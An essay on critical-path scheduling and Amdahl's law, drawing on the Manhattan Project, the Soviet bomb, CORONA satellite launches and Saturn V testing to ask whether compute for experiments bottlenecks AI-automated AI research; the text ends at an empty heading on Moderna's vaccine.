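# Physical production and testing as the slowest step in crash programs, and whether compute plays that part in automated AI research

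## Critical paths and what makes a step slow

A crash program is a project that a government or company funds and prioritizes so that it finishes as early as possible, with cost a secondary concern. Examples include the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War and the race for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. A common generalization is that the slow part is usually physical production or testing rather than thinking. The designers finish, and then everyone waits for a plant to make the material, a rocket to fly or a medical trial to gather enough cases.

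The same idea now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, and researchers disagree about how much this will speed up progress. Some expect limited computing power ("compute") for experiments to hold automated researchers back, much as production and testing held back earlier projects. Others think AI experiments are too cheap, fast and easy to repeat for the comparison to hold. Both the generalization and the comparison are claims about schedules, which engineers have had a precise vocabulary for since the 1950s.

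### The critical path

In late 1956 the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to find a better way to schedule construction work. Walker took the problem to the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, where the mathematician James Kelley turned it into a calculation. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the method. The planner splits the project into jobs and records how long each takes and which other jobs must finish before it can begin. A job that depends on several others can start only when the last of them is done. The planner works forward through the jobs to find the earliest date the project can end, then backward from that date to find the latest each job can finish without making the project late.

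Kelley and Walker called a job critical if it had exactly as much time available as it needed, because any delay to it would delay the project by a similar amount. They called jobs with time to spare floaters. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the earliest finishing date, and every job on it is critical. A step is serial if it cannot start until another has finished, and extra people or money do not remove that wait.

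Kelley and Walker originally called the critical path the "main chain". *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) credits the term "critical path" to the developers of PERT, a scheduling method that the US Navy produced at about the same time for its Polaris missile program.

Engineers also call the slowest item on the critical path the long pole. In *Microspeak*, the Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen (2008) gives the example of a project with three independent parts, where the long pole is the part that will finish last. Chen thinks the phrase probably refers to a tent, whose longest pole determines its height. The phrase seems to date from around 1970. The columnist William Safire cited a use supposedly from 1947, but Shapiro (2008), in *Safire on "Long Pole in the Tent"*, traced that date to an error in Google Books. The document came from the Congress of 1971 to 1973.

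DuPont's first live test of the method, on a $10 million chemical plant in New Jersey, showed why it matters which jobs are critical. Kelley and Walker's calculations took two months off the authorized schedule at no extra cost, and a further two months for a 1% rise in the variable direct cost. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical, so only those needed to be sped up. A manager without the diagram, they wrote, would first protest that a four-month gain was impossible, then quote an enormous price, and then start an "across-the-board" crash program. Walker later called this habit of adding manpower to every job at once "commonplace and stupid". Experienced planners could also miss critical jobs. Of 156 deliveries and design releases that the plant was waiting for, seven turned out to be critical, and DuPont's regular scheduling group had missed three of them. This is a reason for some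 caution about confident recollections of what delayed a famous project.

The basic critical path method accounts for which job must follow which, but not for how many workers or machines are available. In one case, Kelley and Walker found that a schedule called for 27 mechanics when the company had eight. Fitting the work to eight mechanics made the critical path about 20% longer, because jobs that could have been done at the same time had to wait for the same people. Compute in AI research is more like the mechanics than like a job on the diagram, because nearly every experiment uses it, and when it runs short, experiments that could have run at the same time have to wait.

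### Amdahl's law

The usual way to estimate how much a project gains when one part of it gets faster comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the idea that engineers could build much faster computers by wiring many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in ordinary use were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. So even if all the other work took no time, the machine could run only five to seven times faster.

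Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the argument has since become a formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. The rest of the work, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

Suppose a project has two months of design followed by ten months of building and testing. Design accounts for two of the twelve months, so p is 1/6. If the designers work twice as fast, the project takes eleven months, a speedup of 12/11, or 1.09. If they work a hundred times as fast, the speedup is just under 1.2. Even if design were instant, the project would still take ten months, a speedup of exactly 1.2. Doubling the speed of building and testing instead would cut the total to seven months, a speedup of 1.71, which is more than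 any improvement in design speed could achieve.

Now suppose the project also needs an access road, which takes four months to build, can start once the design is done, and isn't needed until the project ends. The road has six months to spare, so building it in a week would not shorten the project, because the road is not on the critical path. But it would become critical if the builders found a way to do their ten months of work in three. The formula would then give a project of five months and a speedup of 2.4, but the road would still take four months after the design, so the real total would be six months and the real speedup 2. Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another, and the new critical path may be only slightly shorter than the old one. Kelley and Walker ran into this constantly, as more and more jobs became critical when they shortened a project.

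The best-known objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes a job of fixed size. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported on three scientific programs that ran on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories and spent between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time on their serial part. For a fixed job, the formula would allow speedups of very roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's group got speedups of more than 1,000 by giving the bigger machine a bigger problem, as scientists normally do. The parallel part of the work grew with the number of processors, while the serial part stayed about the same.

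This is a good objection for computing, but less good for a crash program. If the aim is one working device at the earliest date, doing more work in the same time does not bring the date forward. A related but stronger objection is that designers who can think much faster may find a design that is quicker to build. If in the invented project they instantly found one that took eight months to build and test instead of ten, the speedup would be 1.5, above the ceiling of 1.2. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling holds only if faster thinking does not shorten the slow step. Much of the dispute about AI research is over whether that condition holds.

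### Why a step resists hurry

Kelley and Walker gave every job a "crash duration", a minimum time that no amount of spending would reduce. They were thinking of construction, where a job might use ten workers but have room for only five. Steps are hard to speed up for different reasons, and what a manager with a large budget can do depends largely on the reason.

Some steps are limited by a physical rate. A plant that makes one kilogram of material a month needs ten months to make ten kilograms, no matter how many people work on the project. Money can shorten the wait by paying for a second plant, but it helps most when spent early. A second plant of the same size would cut the wait to five months if it were ready on the first day. If it took six months to build, the first plant would have made six kilograms by then, and the two together would make the remaining four in another two months,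 for a total of eight months.

Other steps are slow because someone has to learn something before the next step can be designed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, each depending on the results of the last. Trammell notes that a good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes in parallel, but someone has to develop it first.

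Spending more on tests can also reduce the number of rounds, but the cost rises quickly. Suppose an engineer must choose among three options at each of four stages. Testing the three options at each stage and picking the best before moving on takes 12 tests and four rounds of waiting. Testing every combination at once takes one round but 81 tests. With a fifth stage, going stage by stage takes 15 tests and testing every combination takes 243. How far spending can shorten the wait for information therefore depends heavily on the cost of a test. A company that can afford only a few flights of a new rocket can shorten it much less than one that can run thousands of small computer experiments.

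Other steps have to wait for events that the project does not control. In a vaccine trial, researchers cannot compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers until enough of them have caught the disease. The sponsor can enroll more volunteers, or enroll them where the disease is spreading, and doubling the number of volunteers will roughly halve the wait if the infection rate holds steady. But if infections fall, the trial slows down however well funded it is. Some questions also have a minimum wait, since a trial must run for at least a year to show whether protection lasts that long.

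### Experiments in AI research

Most modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer processes data and adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the model performs well. A typical AI experiment changes one part of this process, such as the mix of data or the rule for adjusting the parameters, and compares the resulting model's test scores with those of a model trained without the change. The experimental model is often much smaller than the one the company plans to release, because researchers want to know whether an idea works before paying to use it at full size.

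People do a good deal of work around each experiment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by a research center at Georgetown University, divides this work roughly between two roles. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. Most of this work corresponds to design in the invented project, and AI systems have taken over more and more of it, starting with the coding. The run itself, in which the chips do the calculations, corresponds to building and testing.

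AI companies use their chips for three purposes that are easy to confuse. Training compute goes to the main runs that produce a model for use. Experiment compute, which some writers call research compute or R&D compute, goes to testing research ideas. Inference compute goes to running finished models, both to answer customers' questions and to run the AI agents that do research. The purpose matters more here than the kind of calculation. For example, a company that runs a finished model to generate data for the next one is technically doing inference, but its accountants will probably book the cost under research and development.

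The final training runs behind released models get most of the public attention but take a small part of the research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax, both of which spent far less in total. The estimates for the Chinese companies have wide margins of error; leaving out a single family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The rest of the spending covers generated data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Still, final runs took a minority of the spending at three quite different companies, so a shortage of research compute is mostly a shortage for work other than those runs.

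Trammell points out that an AI experiment has "serial depth", because many of its calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but finishing each one sooner takes technical advances such as faster chips. An AI experiment can therefore be slow in two of the ways described above, because the chips calculate at a limited rate and because the researchers may need one result before they can plan the next test. Most AI experiments do not have to wait for anything like an infection.

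Two questions remain. The first is whether production and testing set the finishing date of past crash programs, or whether some were held up by the lack of an idea or by calculations that nobody could yet do fast enough. The second is whether compute for experiments sets the pace of AI research now that AI systems can do much of the thinking.

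## Making the material: the atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the strongest historical case for production as the slow step. An atomic bomb needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), and in 1942 nobody had more than laboratory samples of either. The US Army built industrial complexes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium and at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. President Roosevelt authorized the full program on December 28, 1942, and a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima a little over 31 months later, on August 6, 1945.

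### Where the money and the workers went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site up to the end of 1945, using figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, gave a count of its staff as of April 23, 1945, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

| Site | Work | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total cost | Staff, April 1945 |
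|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium | $1,188 million | 63% | about 79,000 |
| Hanford | Plutonium | $390 million | 21% | about 6,500 |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | $74 million | 4% | about 6,100 |

The total was $1.89 billion, including another $70 million for research and development outside these sites. Even if that $70 million and the whole Los Alamos budget are counted as spending on thinking, they come to less than 8% of the total.

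The staff numbers understate the size of Hanford, because the construction workers had left by April 1945. Its population had reached 50,000 in the summer of 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history from the US Department of Energy. Employment across the whole project peaked at about the same time, at 125,310. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) points out that Los Alamos is barely visible on the army's graph of contractor employment, with a couple of thousand people at most. Groves's higher figure presumably includes soldiers. Workers also quit constantly, with about 20% of Hanford's construction force leaving every month. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. His broader history of the program, *The Manhattan Project*, puts Oak Ridge and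 Hanford at roughly 80% of both the labor and the expense.

The spending doesn't prove that the plants determined when the bomb was ready, and the project's dates are better evidence. Amdahl's formula depends on shares of time, not money, and an expensive job can finish months before its output is needed. Groves also paid for several ways of making the material at once because nobody knew which would work, which raised production's share of the spending.

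### The wait for uranium

The bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and the Oak Ridge plants existed to raise that share to about 80%. The army recorded its shipments to Los Alamos in a top-secret appendix to its history of the project. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, used that record to work out how much enriched uranium Oak Ridge had sent by each date. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium.

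| Date | Enriched uranium shipped so far | Average rate since the previous entry | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 1944 | 3.3 kg | 53 g a day | 0.05 |
| October 28, 1944 | 3.7 kg | 58 g a day | 0.06 |
| November 19, 1944 | 5.4 kg | 77 g a day | 0.08 |
| March 4, 1945 | 26.4 kg | 200 g a day | 0.41 |
| March 25, 1945 | 31.9 kg | 262 g a day | 0.50 |
| April 22, 1945 | 38.7 kg | 241 g a day | 0.60 |
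| May 20, 1945 | 44.6 kg | 212 g a day | 0.70 |
| July 17, 1945 | 64.3 kg | 340 g a day | 1.00 |
| August 12, 1945 | 80.8 kg | 633 g a day | 1.26 |
| September 9, 1945 | 104.4 kg | 842 g a day | 1.63 |
| December 2, 1945 | 204.9 kg | 1,197 g a day | 3.19 |

The weights may be slightly off. The army recorded the amount of uranium-235 in the shipments, and Wellerstein calculated the total weight from that amount and the degree of enrichment. It is unclear whether the recorded enrichment is for the latest batch or for everything sent so far, though he suspects the two were close.

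Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By March 4, Oak Ridge had shipped only about two-fifths of the uranium for one bomb. The rest took until about July 17, roughly five months after the freeze, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima less than three weeks later.

In Kelley and Walker's terms, the design was a floater. Finishing it a year earlier would not have made the bomb ready any sooner, and finishing it a month or two later probably would not have delayed the bomb. The design may have had even more slack than the dates show, since a laboratory that does not expect its uranium until summer has little reason to freeze a design early. Production had much less slack. Builders broke ground for the first big separation plant at Oak Ridge on February 18, 1943, about seven weeks after Roosevelt's authorization, and the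 shipment that completed the 64 kg came 29 months after the groundbreaking.

Groves could therefore forecast the date quite well. In April 1945 he told the Secretary of War that the first uranium bomb should be ready about August 1, the second before the end of the year, and later ones about every 60 days. The second would have been ready sooner, by mid-September according to Wellerstein, or about September 29 if one draws a straight line between the September and December entries in his table. He adds that the army would probably not have built a second bomb of this type, because it planned to use the uranium with plutonium in a different design. The postwar program wanted such designs partly because they made its scarce plutonium go further, so design work could sometimes make up for a shortage of material.

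Wellerstein notes that the shortage also left too little uranium for a full test of the uranium bomb, though the scientists were confident enough to use it without one. A test in late July would have used up the only bomb's worth and delayed the first usable weapon until the second half of September.

In December 1942 the program's scientific leaders expected six bombs in the first half of 1945. By the summer the project had built three, including the plutonium device tested in July. The uranium bomb is the clearer example of a design that was finished before there was enough material to build it, because Los Alamos had much more trouble designing the plutonium bomb.

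The 31 months also leave out an earlier delay that had little to do with production or design, since production set the date only after the United States had decided to build the bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how a badly run committee with few resources oversaw the American effort in its first years. In 1941 a British report argued that a bomb was feasible, and the committee's head filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, discovered this when he visited. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it committed to building one and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

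### How much better ideas sped up the plants

Uranium shipments to Los Alamos rose more than sixfold, from about 53 grams a day in the two weeks before October 21, 1944, to about 340 between late May and mid-July 1945. At the October rate, Los Alamos would have waited until December 1947 for its 64 kg, and at the following winter's rate, until early September 1945. If the increase came from people finding better ways to run the plants, then the thinking that helped set the date was about production at Oak Ridge.

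Much of the early delay at Oak Ridge came from inexperience. The first plant there separated uranium with large magnets, in rings of tanks that the engineers called racetracks. Groves wanted the first racetrack running by July 1, 1943. During attempts to run it that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut it down in December. The second racetrack did little better in January, and the first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Gosling attributes these problems to the fact that nobody had tried the technology in a pilot plant first.

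This delay differed from waiting for a working plant to produce its daily grams. The engineers had to run the machines, see what broke and fix it. More designers could not have found the rust in the oil before the machines were running. Money helped with some other problems. When copper ran short, for example, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnets.

By the winter of 1944–45 twelve racetracks were running, nine for the first stage of enrichment and three for the second. Atomic Archive credits that winter's progress to better performance at every plant and to a schedule for moving partly enriched uranium between them. The company operating the racetracks had made them more reliable by improving the maintenance and the chemistry. Kenneth Nichols, who commanded Oak Ridge, coordinated the schedule.

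The account gives no numbers for how much came from new facilities and how much from better ideas, and the two are hard to separate even in principle. Some of the later racetracks used an improved design with more beams in each tank, so building them also put a new idea into use. Linking the separation processes was another good idea, but it depended on having other plants to link.

Oak Ridge eventually had three plants for separating uranium, each using a different process: electromagnetic separation in the racetracks, gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion. By the spring of 1945 the uranium went through thermal diffusion first, then gaseous diffusion, and finally the racetracks. Gosling describes a decision in the late summer of 1943 to use the gaseous diffusion plant as a feeder for the racetracks, more than a year before the equipment was ready. Ord writes that the project realized "very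 late in the war" that it should chain the processes together, but that is true only of the full chain.

Thermal diffusion is the only link with an estimate of the time it saved. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing the process for the Navy. In late April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves suggesting that slightly enriched uranium from thermal diffusion could feed the racetracks. He thought this could raise their output by 30% to 40%, which Groves's reviewers considered optimistic. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running, but it was not finished until about March 1945, some eleven months after Oppenheimer's letter. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalled congressional testimony that the plant had shortened the war by seven days.

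A week's shipments that summer, at 340 to 630 grams a day, came to between 2.4 and 4.4 kg, or 4% to 7% of what the bomb needed. This estimate is rough because it relies on a recollection of someone else's testimony and assumes that shortening the war by a week means finishing the bomb a week sooner. Still, the plant cost less than 1% of the project's budget, so saving a week was a good return.

The same idea would have helped more if the program had acted on it earlier. The program's leaders saw reports on Abelson's work in the summer of 1942 and, having considered the process only as a way to do all of the enrichment, concluded that it would take too long to contribute much. In early 1943 one of their advisers suggested using it for only the first part of the enrichment, but the committee in charge decided against it. Groves later wrote that if he had understood the possibilities, he would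 have built a bigger plant much sooner, which would have had an appreciable effect on output in June and July 1945.

The gaseous diffusion plant had a harder problem, because the army committed to it before anyone could make a good enough version of the barrier, the porous material that the gas had to pass through. It was the most expensive plant in the program, at 27% of the total cost. Work on the main building started in September 1943. At the beginning of 1944 there was still no satisfactory barrier, and by the summer even the British, who had championed the process, had given up on it. Groves ordered a crash program on the barrier alone so that the plant would not stand idle. By the following winter the plant had its barriers and was going through leak tests. All of this would count as production in the accounts, but for a time the plant's main problem was that nobody had invented a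 good enough barrier.

Physics also affected how much production capacity the army needed. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much fissile material as earlier estimated, so Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic complex. With a better estimate in 1942, he might have started that expansion months earlier.

The biggest missed idea may have been the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it. The American program tried centrifuges and dropped them. Small teams got them to work after the war, and Ord reports that they became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The improvements were relatively minor and used existing engineering techniques. He thinks the wartime American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then considered only small changes to it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a centrifuge plant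 would also have taken time to build. But a plant that needed far less equipment for the same work could have changed the schedule by much more than seven days.

So the limit from Amdahl's law applies to designing the uranium bomb, where faster thinking would have gained nothing, but not to working out how to separate uranium. Better ideas about separation could have brought the date forward, possibly by a lot. But they helped only after someone had built and debugged the equipment, so an idea in 1942 was much more useful than the same idea in 1944.

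### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because it got much of the design without working it out. By 1945 Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. One of its sources was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos. The Soviet program had existed since 1939, but it lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941. Ord estimates that it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff when it revived in 1943. Stalin gave it top priority only after Hiroshima, in August 1945. The Soviets tested their first bomb, a close copy of the American one, on August 29, 1949.

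Four years is a long time to copy something. The Soviet schedule looks very much like the American one for plutonium, moved back by four years:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor runs | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First large production reactor runs | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First test of a plutonium bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Time from first reactor to test | about 31 months | about 32 months |

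The Americans had to invent a working bomb during those 31 months. The Soviets mostly did not, and they took just as long.

The Soviet program spent most of the 16 months before its first reactor getting materials for it. The reactor needed a great deal of uranium and very pure graphite, and Soviet industry had to learn to make both to the required standard. Ord writes that most of the countries that tried to build a bomb got uranium fairly easily, but that the Soviet Union and Japan found it a significant constraint. The American plutonium program used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

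Soviet teams searched occupied Germany for uranium, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, said that what they found let the first plutonium-producing reactor start about a year earlier. His statement is the best evidence that ore was on the critical path.

After that, the steps mostly had to be done one after another. Builders needed about 18 months after the small reactor in Moscow to get a production reactor running in the Urals. The uranium had to spend months in that reactor before it contained enough plutonium to be worth extracting. The separation plant started up around the end of 1948 and did not accumulate enough plutonium for one bomb until the middle of 1949. Copying did not save much labor either. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, somewhat more than his figure for the American project during the war.

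Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the spying, but it is a large saving for a program whose slow step was production. One reason is that the spies reported on more than bomb design. Fuchs, for example, had worked on gaseous diffusion before he went to Los Alamos. The Soviets also knew from August 1945 that both kinds of bomb worked, so they could put plutonium first without worrying that the whole approach might fail. Groves had funded several approaches partly because he lacked that assurance. Some of the value of this information therefore lay in helping managers decide what to build.

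The war had wrecked much of Soviet industry, and a richer country with plenty of ore might have copied the bomb faster. The four years the Soviet Union took show that a design was not enough to get a bomb quickly, but they do not show the shortest time in which any country could have made the material.

In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, studied bomb design separately from plutonium production. Its Nth Country Experiment tested whether a few young physicists with no weapons experience could design a credible atomic bomb from unclassified information. They did so with about three person-years of work over two and a half years, though they had the great advantage of knowing that such bombs worked.

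## Flight tests and patient trials

The bomb programs had to wait for material, while other crash programs had a finished product early and then had to wait to find out whether it worked. Rocket engineers usually have to learn from one flight before the next is worth launching. Vaccine developers can't tell whether a vaccine works until enough of their trial volunteers have caught the disease.

### Masked faults

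A rocket's first stage has to burn properly before the second can fire, and the second has to reach orbit before a satellite's camera can run. A failed flight usually ends at its first fault, so the engineers learn little about the parts that had not yet run, which may have faults of their own.

Suppose a new rocket has k faults, one behind another, and the program can launch once every τ months. The first flight exposes the first fault, and the engineers fix it. The second flight gets as far as the second fault, and so on. After k failures the next flight succeeds. Counting the wait before the first launch, the time to success is

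T = (k + 1)τ

With five faults and launches two months apart, the formula gives a year. It does not include the number of engineers. A bigger staff may fix each fault sooner, but once a fix takes less than two months, everyone still has to wait for the next launch. Buying more rockets and launch pads can reduce τ, but not below the time needed to study one flight and prepare the next. For a small AI experiment, τ may be only hours.

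Finding faults on the ground reduces k instead. If ground tests catch three of the five faults, the year becomes six months.

The formula assumes that each flight exposes exactly one fault and that every fix works the first time. It also leaves out random failures. If a flight has eight steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole flight works only 43% of the time, even with no design faults.

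### CORONA

In the late 1950s the United States did not know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. American U-2 spy planes could photograph Soviet territory, but Soviet radar tracked them, and officials expected to lose one eventually. In early 1958 the CIA and the Air Force started CORONA, a photographic satellite meant to serve until better ones were ready. The CIA (1995) published Kenneth Greer's classified 1973 history of the program in *CORONA: America's First Satellite Program*.

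The plan was to launch a camera on a Thor missile with a second stage called Agena. After the camera exposed its film, a capsule would carry the film back to Earth. Small rockets would spin the capsule to keep it steady, and a larger retro-rocket would slow it so that it fell out of orbit. An airplane would then catch the capsule by its parachute near Hawaii.

Design went quickly. The contractors started work in April 1958 and submitted their designs for a first review in May. The project's leaders expected a first launch by June 1959, and it came almost four months early. The first launch with a camera came on June 25, 1959, and the first film came back nearly 14 months later. To hide the program's purpose, the government called the satellites Discoverer and described them as scientific.

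| Launch | Date | Camera | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | January 21, 1959 | No | Explosive bolts and small rockets on the Agena fired during a test on the pad |
| Discoverer I | February 28, 1959 | No | No radio signal; probably fell near the South Pole |
| II | April 13, 1959 | No | Reached orbit; a programming error released the capsule too early, and it came down near Spitsbergen |
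| III | June 3, 1959 | No | Agena apparently fired downward, into the Pacific |
| IV | June 25, 1959 | Yes | Did not reach orbit |
| V | August 13, 1959 | Yes | Abnormally cold inside; camera failed on the first orbit; a spin-rocket failure sent the capsule into a higher orbit |
| VI | August 19, 1959 | Yes | Camera failed on the second orbit; retro-rocket failed |
| VII | November 7, 1959 | Yes | Did not reach orbit |
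| VIII | November 20, 1959 | Yes | Badly stretched orbit; camera failed; parachute did not open |
| IX | February 4, 1960 | Yes | Did not reach orbit |
| X | February 19, 1960 | Yes | Thor swerved after launch, and the safety officer destroyed it |
| XI | April 15, 1960 | Yes | Camera worked and exposed all its film; spin rockets failed, and the capsule was lost |
| XII | June 29, 1960 | No | Did not reach orbit |
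| XIII | August 10, 1960 | No | Capsule came down off course; a ship recovered it from the ocean |
| XIV | August 18, 1960 | Yes | An airplane caught the capsule, with its film, the next day |

The program made most of its changes during two pauses in launching. The first began after Discoverer VIII, when a panel of consultants recommended much more testing of individual parts before assembly. Engineers had found that the acetate film tore in the vacuum of space and jammed the camera, so Eastman Kodak supplied a polyester film. The engineers also changed the satellite's paint to control its temperature and cut its weight to improve its chances of reaching orbit, sometimes by removing surplus metal with tin snips and files. In the second pause, after Discoverer XI, they replaced the spin rockets, which tended to explode, with jets of cold gas.

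The film problem shows how one failure could mask another. Discoverer IV carried a camera but did not reach orbit, so its engineers learned nothing about how the film behaved in space. The next three cameras to reach orbit all failed. The program then lost two more satellites before they reached orbit, and the polyester film did not run in orbit until Discoverer XI in April 1960. The cold-gas system first flew on Discoverer XII, which also failed to reach orbit, so engineers could not see it work until August.

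Richard Bissell, who ran the program for the CIA, found this more frustrating than testing airplanes. After most airplane faults, the pilot can describe what happened and engineers can inspect the machine. A failed satellite left only telemetry, the measurements it had radioed to the ground. Bissell's team guessed at the cause, made a fix and launched again. If that flight failed too, they knew they had guessed wrong.

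The record fits the formula only loosely. About eight different problems caused the 12 failed flights: the booster's control, the Agena's aim, the timing of the capsule's release, the film, the temperature, the spin rockets, the retro-rocket and the parachute. For eight problems, the formula predicts the first success on the ninth flight, but it came on the thirteenth. At an average of 41 days between launches, those four extra flights took about five and a half months.

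Much of that difference came from repeated failures to reach orbit. The Agena had to be within about 1.1 degrees of the right angle when it entered orbit, and missing that margin a second time did not expose a new fault. But Discoverer VIII exposed problems with the orbit, the camera and the parachute in a single flight. Some faults also appeared in ground tests, where several spin rockets had blown up before Discoverer XI.

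The catch over the Pacific was among the cheapest things to test. Airplane crews practiced on parachutes dropped from the air and missed a third of one group of 74. With one of the designs intended for real use, they caught only four out of 15. The main problem was that the parachutes fell too fast, and the program had a slower one ready by the time it had a satellite to launch. Discovering the problem through satellite launches would have taken far longer, since most of the early satellites never got as far as opening a parachute.

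After Discoverer XIV, three of the next four camera flights still failed to return usable film. Looking back on 1961, Greer suggested that several sets of problems had existed all along, some "masked by others". Fixing the cameras and capsules, for example, had made trouble with the Agena's power supply more noticeable. The next series of satellites, which flew from February 1962 to December 1963, returned film on 20 of 26 flights.

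### All-up testing of the Saturn V

Engineers usually dealt with masked faults by testing a rocket one piece at a time. NASA first planned to fly the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, with a live first stage and dummy upper stages. It would add the other live stages only after the first had worked in flight. This approach makes a failure easier to understand and wastes less hardware, but it takes many flights.

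In September 1963, reviewers told George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, that the program would miss President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. According to *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015), they thought the first landing might come in late 1971. A month later Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first flight would use three live stages and a complete spacecraft. The Air Force had already tried this approach on its Minuteman missile.

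The order reduced the number of flights NASA would need even if nothing went wrong. Testing three stages and a spacecraft takes at least four successful flights if the program adds one live piece at a time, but all-up testing can do it in one. If there are also k masked faults, the totals are k + 4 and k + 1. All-up testing therefore saves three flights but does not reduce k, and an early failure also destroys the upper stages and the spacecraft.

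Much of the saving came from flying astronauts sooner. Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA center that developed the rocket, recalled in *Saturn the Giant* that engineers had expected at least ten flights without a crew and a landing on perhaps the seventeenth. The new plan sounded reckless to engineers at the center, but von Braun came to think Mueller's reasoning was "impeccable". A rocket with water in place of its upper stages would be much shorter than the real one, so it would bend differently and air would flow around it differently. Filling dummy stages with liquid hydrogen would solve this, but then the engineers might as well burn the hydrogen and test the engines.

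Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, told NASA's centers to plan on two successful flights before putting a crew on board. The official schedule was more cautious, with the first crew on the seventh Saturn V in April 1968. The third Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon in December 1968, and the sixth launched Apollo 11 for the first landing in July 1969.

The first six Saturn Vs flew about four months apart on average. At that rate, a seventeenth flight would have come in the spring of 1973. At the faster rate in Mueller's schedule, it would have come in late 1970, still too late for a 1969 landing. These dates probably exaggerate somewhat how much time all-up testing saved, because a rocket with dummy upper stages could have started flying earlier. The first stage reached the launch site in September 1966, four months before the second stage. Still, von Braun was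 probably right that NASA could not have landed on the Moon in 1969 without all-up testing.

NASA saved time by making fewer test flights, but lost some of it to problems on the ground. In mid-1966 it hoped to launch the first Saturn V early the following year. *Apollo 4*, a history of that flight, describes how the second stage held up everything else, first because of development problems and then because technicians found cracks. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in another Apollo spacecraft. NASA then inspected the spacecraft on the Saturn V more closely and recorded 1,407 discrepancies in its wiring. The rocket flew on November 9, 1967.

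Meanwhile, changes to the launch pad's oxygen system had put the pad five weeks behind schedule. This did not delay anything else, because the rocket was not ready.

The first flight went well, though *Apollo 4* says a failure would have been "a major catastrophe". On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage did not restart in orbit. Von Braun credited mathematical analysis and shaking tests on the ground with solving the vibration quickly. NASA put the three astronauts of Apollo 8 on the next Saturn V and sent them to the Moon without first checking its repairs on another uncrewed flight.

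NASA had therefore avoided a flight by accepting that people would be on board if a repair failed or the early shutdowns had masked another fault. It made similar choices later. According to NASA, its November 1967 plan pointed to a landing by late 1969 after many other flights, and early successes gave it the confidence to skip some of them. Ground tests and analysis can replace flights when engineers understand a problem well enough, as they did on Apollo 8.

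### Moderna's vaccine

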